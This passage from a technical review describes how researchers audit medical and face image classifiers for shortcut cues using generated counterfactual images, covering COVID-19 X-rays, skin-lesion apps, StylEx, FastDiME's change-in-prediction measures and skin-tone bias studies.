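The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the group created and audited hundreds of models, because training is partly random and the same procedure can produce different models. The researchers did not retrain a classifier on data with the markers removed. They recommended collecting and processing X-rays the way the hospitals using the classifier would, and predicting how much disease is visible instead of a yes-or-no label.

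*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each respond to one kind of cue. If such a classifier can tell positive films from negative ones, the cue is correlated with the label. This method detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Because the method tests the data, it doesn't establish whether a classifier trained on COVIDx uses these cues.

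*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, a 2021 review, found that none of the COVID-19 models it identified were of potential clinical use because of flaws in their methods or biases in their data. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. Hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

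### Five skin-cancer classifiers

The same group next audited classifiers closer to real products. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that help distinguish melanoma, the most deadly skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes such as moles.

- DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the original data.
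- ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier, and a later version of it has approval for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps. The researchers extracted the networks from the app files.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the classifier that won a melanoma competition in 2020.

The developers of some other classifiers declined to share their models. The researchers used 20,260 images from the ISIC collection, taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and 889 ordinary photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. They also measured accuracy on 282 photographs that could not have been in any classifier's training data, and none of the classifiers did well on them.

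#### Making the pairs

The generator is a GAN that trains against the classifier under study. It receives an image and a target, which is one of ten intervals for the classifier's output, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. Its training minimises

$$L_G = \lambda_{\text{GAN}} L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_f L_f.$$

The terms correspond to realism, closeness to the original image and the classifier's answer, as in the searches described earlier. The closeness term, L_rec, also requires that the generator can turn the edited image back into the original. The researchers lowered its weight, λ_rec, from 100 in the original method to 3 to make the differences visible to people. The size of the edits therefore depends partly on their choice of weight.

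They also changed the GAN's test of realism. In the original method, the opposing network compares generated images with real images that receive the target answer, which rewards the generator for copying whatever is typical of those images. If photographs of malignant lesions often contained a ruler, for example, the generator might add rulers even if they didn't affect the classifier's answer. The new version compares generated images with real images of any kind, so the generator gains little from changes that don't affect the classifier's answer.

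The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier and image collection. Each generator turned an original image into two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. Comparing these two versions has an advantage over comparing one of them with the original, because any change the generator makes to every image appears in both.

After discarding pairs with visible artefacts or the wrong classifier output, two dermatologists independently reviewed the rest without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. The results therefore leave out any change they overlooked or could not describe.

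#### What the dermatologists saw

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Dermatologists' view |
|---|---|---|
| darker lesion | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | a sign of melanoma |
| more colours in the lesion | usually more malignant | a sign of melanoma |
| irregular pigment network | used by DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | a sign of melanoma |
| brown spots on the surrounding skin | differs between classifiers | in no diagnostic guideline, may reflect age or sun exposure |
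| hair on the surrounding skin | usually more benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant on photographs | no established sign, may reflect the part of the body |
| pink tint | differs between classifiers | no established sign |
| darker surrounding skin | more malignant on ordinary photographs | no established sign |

Darker lesions were the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted them in most of the pairs. This suggests that the classifiers mainly rely on a feature that doctors also use. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, which may partly explain its unusual response to dermatoscope images.

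Cues in the surrounding skin are harder to judge. Brown spots may indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. Someone estimating a patient's risk might therefore accept that cue, but it would be spurious to someone assessing only the lesion's appearance. Skin grooves are similarly ambiguous because they may reflect the patient's age or the part of the body. They made Scanoma and ModelDerm lean towards "benign", and Scanoma called one benign lesion melanoma partly because the surrounding skin had few grooves. A colour tint, by contrast, probably comes from lighting or camera settings and has no plausible medical meaning.

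Software can shift a picture's colour without a generator, so the researchers tested the tint directly on all 20,260 ISIC images. They recorded each classifier's average output over a range of tints. Pinker images made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is better evidence than the hand edits in the X-ray audit because it covers a whole dataset.

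DeGrave, Cai and colleagues take this result as support for the other attributes. It supports the method, but colour is the easiest attribute to isolate. They could not add or remove a pigment network or skin grooves in a real picture without altering something else. The evidence for those features is that they recur in generated pairs whose two images the classifier labels differently. The frequency of a difference is also a poor measure of its influence. That frequency depends on how many images could show the feature, what the generator tends to produce and how easily a dermatologist notices the change.

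#### Skin tone

Surrounding skin tone was the second most common difference in the pairs from ordinary photographs, and the malignant version consistently had the darker skin. This difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training data contained only light skin. Earlier research had found that skin classifiers do worse on darker skin, but the researchers here were not looking for skin tone.

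The finding does not show that any of the classifiers responds to skin tone itself. Some edits darkened only the rim of the lesion, which makes it look larger, or an area in shadow. Others darkened the skin more evenly, which could represent a different skin tone, poorer lighting or a combination of the two. The researchers note that either explanation would be worrying, because cameras often reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin, so a classifier that responds to lighting could still treat patients differently by skin tone. The colour experiment does not show which explanation is right, because it tested a pink tint, not darkness.

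#### Agreement and repairs

The researchers also compared the dermatologists' choice of the more suspicious image with the classifier's answer, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers, except for ModelDerm, whose κ was negative on dermatoscope images. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier can therefore respond to roughly the right features and still make more mistakes than one that doesn't.

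The audit did not include retraining. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023. In an interview with Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior authors, described a mistaken link between hair and melanoma and said that such an audit would give developers a chance to correct the problem.

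### StylEx on eyes and chest X-rays

In the images from both audits above, several things change together. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues set out to separate these changes in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), so that one striking difference would not hide the others. Their generator, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that represents an image as a list of "style" numbers, many of which each control one visible property.

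An ordinary StyleGAN2 might fail to represent a subtle feature that matters to the classifier, so StylEx uses the classifier during training. An encoder turns each real image into the generator's internal code, and the generator rebuilds the image from that code and the classifier's output for the original. The rebuilt image must resemble the original and produce a similar output and similar internal activity in the classifier.

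After training, the search for attributes works as follows:

1. Take an image and raise or lower one style number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation.
2. Generate the new image and record how much the classifier's probability changes.
3. Repeat this for every style number and for many images.
4. Rank the style numbers by the share of images in which the probability changes by more than 0.15, and discard those that push it up in some images and down in others.

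The researchers then showed the top attributes to a panel of machine learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. The specialists described what changed in the picture, and the whole panel discussed why that change might help the classifier. The researchers applied the method to eight tasks.

| Images | Task | AUROC | An attribute that raised the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
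|---|---|---|---|---|
| outer eye | cataract | 0.87 | spokes in the lens | known sign |
| outer eye | high blood sugar | 0.70 | paler eyelid margin | possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| outer eye | low haemoglobin | 0.79 | thicker eyeliner | confounded by sex and age |
| retina | male sex | 0.94 | more visible vessels behind the retina | contradicts earlier studies, perhaps due to the dataset |
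| retina | smoker | 0.71 | wider veins | known association |
| retina | high blood pressure | 0.78 | narrower small arteries | known association |
| chest X-ray | abnormal | 0.97 | darker film | probably due to how staff take the films |
| chest X-ray | Black patient | 0.96 | more visible bones | cause unclear, possibly bone density |

The cataract result is a useful control because doctors can see the spokes and would expect the classifier to use them. Lang and colleagues intended to study only classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher, but the smoking and blood sugar classifiers are closer to 0.7. Explanations of weak classifiers are harder to interpret because those classifiers have found less signal.

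#### The attributes judged to be confounded

The eyeliner attribute is the clearest example. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eyeliner. The researchers had also trained the network to predict sex, and the same attribute raised its predicted probability that the patient was female. The panel concluded that developers would need to address this before considering such a classifier for use. The classifier also responded to a real sign of low haemoglobin, less prominent blood vessels in the eye.

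For abnormal chest X-rays, the attribute was exposure. The panel thought that bedside films, which staff often take of sicker patients, vary more in exposure than standard ones. The same difference in technique separated the positive and negative films in the Spanish COVID-19 data. The article is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In the results section, darker, over-exposed films are more likely to be classified as abnormal, while the abstract attributes this to under-exposure.

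For the race classifier, a higher collarbone in the image lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel would have expected the opposite, because higher collarbones are typical of bedside films and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates. It suggested that the training data might be unusual in having a higher proportion of white patients among the bedside films than among the standard ones. This explanation may be right, but the panel proposed it only after seeing the result. The panel also judged lung volume to be a probable confounder, because it varies with social and environmental factors and with who gets screened for lung disease.

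#### How strong the evidence is

StylEx gives more direct evidence about the classifier than the CycleGAN images do, because Lang and colleagues selected each attribute by its effect on the classifier's output. But they measured that effect on generated images, and the generator had learned from the same data as the classifier. If women in that data often wear eyeliner, changing the style number for eyeliner might also slightly alter other features of the eye. Drawing eyeliner on real photographs would test this, much as Jeanneret and colleagues did with red make-up on cheeks. Lang and colleagues report no such test. They describe their findings as hypotheses and say the method was not designed to establish causes.

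They also did not retrain any classifier to remove a cue. They suggest training separate classifiers for bedside and standard films, changing how often certain images appear in training, and asking people to remove make-up before being photographed. Asking people to remove make-up could make the data cleaner but less like the pictures the classifier would later receive, since patients may not want to remove theirs.

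The method also has practical limits. The specialists could not describe some of the attributes, and large changes to a style number can produce unrealistic pictures. StyleGAN2 needs a lot of data and computing power. It works best on standardised images, such as X-rays and photographs of the retina, and can work poorly on ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, distance and lighting vary.

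Newer generators may ease some of these limits. *PRISM* (Havaei, 2025) presents a diffusion model that produces high-resolution versions of a chest X-ray from a text description, for example to show how the same patient might look without a disease. The model is meant to help doctors understand an image, and using it to audit a classifier would still require the kind of test on real films that the COVID-19 researchers ran.

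## Adding or removing a suspected cue

An edit chosen to flip the decision of a classifier for enlarged hearts might erase a pacemaker, reshape the heart and darken the X-ray all at once. A radiologist would then have to decide which of these changes mattered. Weng and colleagues object to this reliance on manual inspection, which makes it hard to measure how much the classifier depends on the pacemaker.

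The auditor chooses a suspected cue, adds or removes it in every test image while leaving the disease unchanged, and records how far the classifier's predicted probability moves. This answers a narrower question than an open search for cues, but it measures the size of the cue's effect on the prediction.

### Measuring the change in prediction

Let f(x) be the classifier's predicted probability of the disease for image x, and let xᶜ be the same image with the cue flipped. Weng and colleagues use two averages over N test images, the mean absolute difference (MAD) and the mean difference (MD):

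$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert f(x_i) - f(x_i^c) \rvert \qquad \text{MD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(x_i) - f(x_i^c)\big)$$

MAD ranges from 0, when the edits don't change the output, to 1, when every edit moves it from one extreme to the other. MD keeps the sign of each change, and Weng and colleagues calculate it separately for images that originally had the cue and images that did not. An example with four invented films shows why they separate the two groups.

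| Film | Pacemaker in the original | Original output | Output after the flip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | no | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| D | no | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The MAD is 0.30. The signed average over all four films is 0.10, because the drop in output from erasing a pacemaker partly cancels the rise from adding one. When the films are grouped by whether they originally showed a pacemaker, the MD is 0.40 for A and B and −0.20 for C and D, as expected if the classifier treats a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. Neither formula uses the correct diagnosis, so an auditor can apply both to films that no doctor has labelled.

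A MAD of 0.30 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even a classifier that ignores pacemakers would score above zero. Generators alter a few pixels unrelated to the cue, and a classifier's output shifts slightly with almost any alteration. These shifts go in both directions, but taking absolute values keeps them from canceling out. Weng and colleagues therefore train a comparison classifier of the same design on data in which the cue is equally common with and without the disease, and test it on the same edited images. In their pacemaker experiment, the comparison classifier had a MAD of 0.12, so a MAD has to be well above 0.12 to be evidence that a classifier relies on pacemakers.

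Comparing the biased classifier with one trained on balanced data is useful but inexact. If an edit also makes the heart slightly smaller, the balanced classifier may react more strongly to that change because it has learned to rely on the heart. The gap between the two would then understate the biased classifier's reliance on the shortcut. An outside auditor who has only the finished classifier can't train a balanced one and needs another baseline.

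### How FastDiME makes the edits

To measure an average, the auditor needs an edited version of every test image, so speed matters. Weng and colleagues therefore built FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.

A separate cue classifier, trained to tell images with a pacemaker from images without one, steers the diffusion model. The edits don't depend on the diagnostic classifier under study, so the auditor can compare it with a balanced classifier on the same edited images.

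Where DiME generates a complete clean image at every step, FastDiME takes the network's estimate of the noise, ε̄, which it needs anyway, and solves the noising equation for the clean image:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The result is an average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy image x_t, so it looks blurred when there is a lot of noise. Weng and colleagues argue that this average is a steadier guide than DiME's image, which is a single random draw from those clean images. With T steps, DiME needs T(T + 1)/2 denoising runs, while FastDiME needs about T. For the 160 steps they use on medical images, DiME needs 12,880 runs and FastDiME needs about 160.

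In the paper's timings on 1,000 face images, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, ACE about 2 hours and 18 minutes, and FastDiME 46 minutes. FastDiME was therefore about 16 times as fast as DiME. The advertised 20-fold speed-up is for a version without the mask.

The mask is the method's other main component. It confines the changes to a small area, and FastDiME works it out from the edit itself:

1. Halfway through the denoising, when the estimated clean image is no longer too blurred, compare that image with the original.
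2. Mark the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, and widen the marked area slightly.
3. Outside the marked area, replace the current image with the original plus the amount of noise that belongs to this step.
4. Take the next guided step, then make a new mask.

ACE also masks its edits, but only after the search has finished and without guidance from the classifier, so the final image may no longer have the intended label. Weng and colleagues tested this on smile edits by adding ACE's repair stage to an unmasked FastDiME. The share of edits with the intended label fell from 99.8% to 64.0%, but it stayed at about 99% when the mask was applied during the search.

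On chest X-rays, the mask reduced the average pixel change from 0.108 to 0.090 without weakening pacemaker removal. Chest drains were harder to remove. Weng and colleagues found that removal lowered the predicted probability of the cue by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for ruler marks and 0.22 for chest drains. They attribute most failures to the cue classifier, which sometimes classifies an unconvincing image as cue-free and then stops guiding the edit.

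### Pacemakers, chest drains, ruler marks and smiles

To check the measure, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases carried the cue. If the measure works, its value should decrease from the 100% dataset to the balanced 50% dataset. They added a fourth task with CelebA faces, in which a smile serves as a cue for age.

| Cue and label | Positives with the cue | AUROC on balanced test images | MAD | Fall in output when the cue is removed | Rise in output when the cue is added |
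|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| ruler marks, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
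| | 50% | 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smile, age | 100% | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

For all four cues, the MAD is highest for the classifier trained with the cue in every positive case, lower at 75%, and lowest for the balanced classifier. The 100% classifier exceeds the balanced one by 0.24 for pacemakers, 0.18 for smiles and 0.10 for the other two cues. At 75%, the gap is only 0.01 to 0.04. For ruler marks, the MAD is 0.10 for the 75% classifier and 0.09 for the balanced one, a difference too small to be convincing evidence of a shortcut. The signed values separate the classifiers better in some cases. For example, removing a pacemaker lowers the output of the 75% classifier by 0.14 but barely changes that of the balanced one.

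Adding a chest drain raises the most biased classifier's output by 0.22, but removing one lowers it by only 0.04. Incomplete removal could explain the difference, since FastDiME erased drains less convincingly than the other cues. A small change after removal can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the cue or that part of the cue is still in the image.

The balanced smile classifier's output falls by 0.09 when editing removes a smile and by 0.04 when editing adds one. If the classifier used smiles consistently, these two edits would move its output in opposite directions, so part of the change probably comes from the editing itself.

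### Acquisition site and sex in brain scans

A generator can erase a pacemaker from a scan because it has edges, but the hospital where the scan was made has no such outline, and its influence may be spread over the contrast, the noise and the mix of patients. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) remove the cue from the activations in the classifier's penultimate layer instead of editing the image. The last layer calculates the diagnosis from these activations.

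One research group used brain MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 with Parkinson's disease and 409 without. They trained a causal generative model of how attributes such as site and sex influence a classifier's activations, and used it to estimate what the activations would have been without one of these attributes. They then measured how well the classifier could still tell patients from healthy people.

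Removing site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. Vigneshwaran and colleagues describe this difference of 0.09 as a 9% gain in performance from using site as a shortcut. Since chance level is 0.5, site accounted for 0.09 of the 0.24 above chance, or more than a third. Removing sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004, and they conclude that the classifier did not use sex as a shortcut.

Earlier tests checked whether an attribute could be read out of a classifier's internal activations. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) asked whether a Parkinson's disease classifier was actually a site classifier. To test whether the diagnosis depends on an attribute, researchers can remove it and measure the loss in performance, since finding it in the activations shows only that the information is available.

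The loss of 0.09 after removing site may overstate the shortcut. Souza and colleagues point out that sites can differ in biological features as well as technical ones. If one site recruited patients with more advanced disease, removing site could also remove some genuine signs of Parkinson's. The small change after removing sex could come from an incomplete removal, but this is less likely because the large effect of site shows that the procedure can remove something. AUROC also depends only on how the scans are ranked, so it can stay the same even if individual predictions change.

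Mathias Wilms's Parkinson's classifier had reached 80% accuracy, and clinicians had approved its heatmaps, before the trouble with multi-site data became clear. MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data* reports this in its account of a talk that Wilms, a co-author of the study, gave at the University of Michigan.

### Skin tone in generated and edited faces

Many people suspect that classifiers use skin tone as a cue, but it is difficult to change without changing anything else in the image. The dermatology audit found darker skin in the images that classifiers labeled malignant, but could not separate skin tone from lighting. Earlier research on faces had a similar difficulty.

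Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used an early form of the change-in-prediction measure. They trained a GAN, G, on CelebA faces, found a direction d in its input numbers z for each attribute, and calculated

$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big],$$

where f is the output of a smile classifier. They varied age, make-up and facial hair, among other attributes, but not skin tone. The classifier's output changed with several of these even though the mouth looked the same to the researchers. The effect was larger for faces whose original output lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so an average over many clear-cut images can make a shortcut look weaker than it is for the doubtful ones.

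Denton and colleagues point out that S can be large either because the classifier responds to the attribute or because the edit changed something else that the classifier responds to. Their own make-up edits often changed the hair as well. They proposed asking people what differed between the images but left this for later work.

#### Holding hair and age fixed

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, built an experiment around human ratings to explain a result from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa. Three commercial gender classifiers had made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups, and two classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained did the same. But skin tone is correlated with hair length in those portraits, and almost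 no light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man would therefore appear biased against dark skin.

The 2018 study *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* used mathematical rules for colour to change only skin type in real photographs, but this method did not extend easily to hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead used a GAN to generate 1,000 sets of eight faces, each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

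In the GAN's input numbers, the direction that shortens hair also makes a face look more masculine. They corrected for this by removing the overlap between the two directions. If n_h is the direction for hair and n_g the one for gender, the corrected direction is

$$\tilde{n}_h = n_h - \frac{n_h \cdot n_g}{n_g \cdot n_g}\, n_g .$$

A step along the corrected direction doesn't change the gender predicted by the linear model that supplied the directions. Since the correction is imperfect, paid annotators also rated every face for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, make-up, facial hair and smiling. The researchers used these ratings, not the GAN's settings, as the ground truth. They discarded unrealistic and ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

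They then fitted a regression for the probability p that a classifier gets a face's gender wrong,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

where each x_j records whether a face has a given attribute. The coefficient β_j estimates the effect of that attribute with the others held fixed. Gender, facial hair, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, and the effect of skin colour was negligible. Comparisons between faces of the same gender and hair length also showed no consistent pattern by skin tone.

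The portraits suggest repairing the training data by adding more dark-skinned women, while the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin tones, along with more children. Whatever the cause, the commercial systems did give more wrong answers for dark-skinned women in the portraits, and Balakrishnan and colleagues did not run those systems on their generated faces.

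The regression can control only for attributes that people have rated. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the GAN tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The earrings could make these women easier for a classifier to recognise, which might cancel out a real disadvantage from darker skin. The researchers also discarded faces whose gender people found ambiguous, and a small effect of skin tone might show most on those faces.

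Other studies do find an effect of skin colour. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), lighter skin made gender classifiers more likely to answer "feminine", and lighter or redder skin made smile classifiers more likely to answer "smiling". According to the same paper, a GAN direction for pale skin also shifts the hue, so lightness and hue need separate tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that an attractiveness classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not to wearing a necklace. The studies used different classifiers, tasks and editing methods, so skin tone could be a shortcut in some of these classifiers but not others.

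#### Real photographs and placebo edits

The most recent of these studies suggests that using generated faces can give misleading results. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) applied the same method to four programs that score how good a picture looks instead of assigning it a label. Developers use these programs to filter training images and tune image generators. Xu took 210 real faces and 54 generated ones and changed only the lightness of the skin, by up to 15 points in either direction on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

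LAION-Aesthetics, one of the four programs, gave higher scores to darker skin and lower scores to lighter skin on the generated faces. On the real faces, this preference reversed and was about 6.5 times smaller. Scores there mainly fell whether the skin was made darker or lighter. An auditor who recorded only the absolute change would have mistaken these lower scores for edited pixels for a response to skin tone.

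Xu also made placebo edits, which apply the same lightness shift to everything except the skin. They lowered scores about as much as the skin edits did, both for LAION-Aesthetics and for a second program, PickScore. The ratio of the two penalties was 0.81 for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 for PickScore, and both confidence intervals include 1. With such placebos, an outside auditor can get a baseline without training a balanced classifier.

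The results are less uniform than the paper's title implies. Only LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore showed a clear fall in both directions on real faces, and a third program, HPSv2, had a small but statistically significant preference for lighter skin. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher. Xu notes that shifting lightness does not reproduce a change in perceived race, which also involves hair and facial features.

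Some researchers do change that whole appearance. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) alters skin tone and facial features in real photographs and keeps the scene fixed, but allows the hairstyle to change where the new face requires it. A difference in a model's answers could then come from any of these changes, so it can't be attributed to skin tone alone. General image editors also risk lightening the skin. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), three of them did so in 62–71% of their outputs, and more often for Indian and Black people than for white people.

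### Skin tone in images of lesions

In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the ISIC archive and used it to generate 81,600 melanoma images, 850 for each combination of sex, age group and Fitzpatrick skin type (a six-step scale from very light to very dark). They measured the share of these melanomas that each of three classifiers recognised, and compared the results with those for real images from the MILK10K collection.

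They conclude that generated and real images show similar trends. For skin type, however, the two sets of images give the same ranking of the three classifiers but different patterns across skin types. MelaNet, the best of the three, recognised the largest share of generated melanomas for type VI, the darkest (70%), and the smallest for type IV (57%). On real images, it did best on type I, the lightest (69%), and worst on type V (35%). The generated images alone would not have identified type V as the group for which MelaNet did worst.

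One reason may be that the generated images did not get darker as the requested skin type rose. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that lighting and camera settings make brightness an unreliable sign of skin type in real images too. They also generated each image from scratch, so no two images show the same lesion on different skin. *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI* describes 10,000 generated images with medium and dark skin that could support a better test, because the GAN that made them takes skin tone as an input and tries to preserve the lesion's structure.

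Skin tone is difficult even to label. Public collections of lesion images often lack skin tone labels, so researchers estimate them from pixel colour. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared four versions of one such method on the same ISIC images and found high disagreement between published studies. An auditor who trained a cue classifier on these labels would test a different cue depending on which version they chose.

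### Cues that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, the auditor has to name the cue first, so a classifier could pass every test and still depend on a cue missing from the auditor's list. Nobody had planned to test earrings, and few auditors would have listed eyeliner as a cue for low haemoglobin or the height of a patient's shoulders as a cue for COVID-19.

Each suspected cue added to the list also takes work. Weng and colleagues had to label pacemakers and ruler marks themselves. They had no chest drain labels for films without disease, so they trained a network on 3,543 annotated films and used its most confident predictions as labels. Cues can also have a combined effect, and even ten yes-or-no cues form 45 pairs.

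A low value rules out only the cue that the auditor flipped. If a text marker usually appears on the same films as a pacemaker, erasing the pacemaker leaves the marker in place, and the classifier may rely on the marker instead. An auditor can use decision-flipping counterfactuals to find other suspected cues and then measure the effect of each with cue-flipping edits, much as the dermatology researchers did with the pink tint.

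## The objection that edits reveal the generator, not the classifier

Erasing a pacemaker from an X-ray measures the pacemaker's effect on the classifier only if the rest of the image stays the same. Sceptics doubt that generators can change only the pacemaker, and that a set of edits can show everything a classifier uses. Some would prefer not to use a generator at all.

### Correlations the generator has learned

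A generator's training does not separate causes from coincidences. If most chest X-rays with a pacemaker in the training data also show an enlarged heart, a generator that erases the pacemaker may shrink the heart as well.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with collapsed lungs. They found that LANCE, which edits an image by changing its text description, could remove the chest drain when the new description removed only the disease. They attribute this to correlations in the diffusion model's training data. In an example from *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), four earlier editors added edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, to the same chest X-ray. Three of them also changed the patient's apparent race, and the fourth changed the apparent age.

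Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, point out that counterfactual images become harder to generate as the attributes in the training data become more strongly correlated, so the problem is worst where an audit matters most. Sometimes a clean edit may not exist. According to *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), changing gender in a CelebA photograph often requires changing the hairstyle too to keep the face realistic.

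An invented classifier for enlarged hearts shows what this does to a measurement. Doctors divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and a ratio above 0.5 usually counts as enlarged. Suppose the classifier's predicted probability rises by 0.04 for each hundredth of this ratio, and by another 0.10 if the film shows a pacemaker. One film has a pacemaker, a ratio of 0.60 and an output of 0.80. The generator erases the pacemaker but also narrows the heart to 0.55. The output falls by

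$$0.10 + 5 \times 0.04 = 0.30.$$

An auditor who attributes the whole fall to the pacemaker overstates its effect by a factor of three. The score of a classifier that ignores pacemakers but responds to the heart by 0.06 per hundredth would also fall by 0.30, so this edit cannot distinguish a classifier with the shortcut from one without it.

| Edit | Fall in output, classifier that uses both | Fall in output, classifier that uses only the heart |
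|---|---|---|
| pacemaker erased, heart narrowed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| pacemaker erased, heart unchanged | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| pacemaker kept, heart narrowed | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Either of the last two edits would distinguish the classifiers. The 0.30 splits into 0.10 and 0.20 because the two effects are additive in this example. In a real network, a pacemaker might matter only when the heart is borderline in size, and then the split depends on which film the auditor starts from.

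### Masks, control edits and a balanced classifier

Masks are an attempt to change only the pacemaker, as in the table's second row. FastDiME derives its mask from the edit itself, so a large enough change to the heart could end up inside the mask. RadEdit instead uses two masks that are independent of the edit. For a collapsed lung, the "edit" mask covers the diseased area and the "keep" mask covers the chest drain. At each denoising step, the text description guides the image only inside the edit mask. Outside it, the diffusion model denoises without a description, which lets the surroundings adjust to the edit. RadEdit then restores the original content inside the keep mask, with noise added to match that step.

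Pérez-García and colleagues tested a classifier on X-rays edited to remove the collapsed lung but keep the drain. The classifier still predicted "collapsed lung" because it was detecting the drains. Removing the disease is a useful alternative to removing the cue, since the drain in the edited image comes from the original X-ray.

The method assumes that the correlated features mostly do not overlap. A pacemaker's battery sits near the collarbone, but its leads run into the heart, so a mask that covers the whole device also covers part of the heart. Hair and gender overlap even more, and a colour tint covers the whole image. The method also requires masks, and Pérez-García and colleagues found that masks predicted by a diffusion model could include support devices, because the model had learned to associate these devices with the disease.

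In a control edit, as in the table's third row, the auditor narrows the heart by the same amount, leaves the pacemaker in place and measures the fall in output. A simpler control is a null edit, which passes the image through the generator without changing any attribute. It measures the damage from reconstruction but would miss the problem with the heart, because the heart shrinks only when the generator removes the pacemaker.

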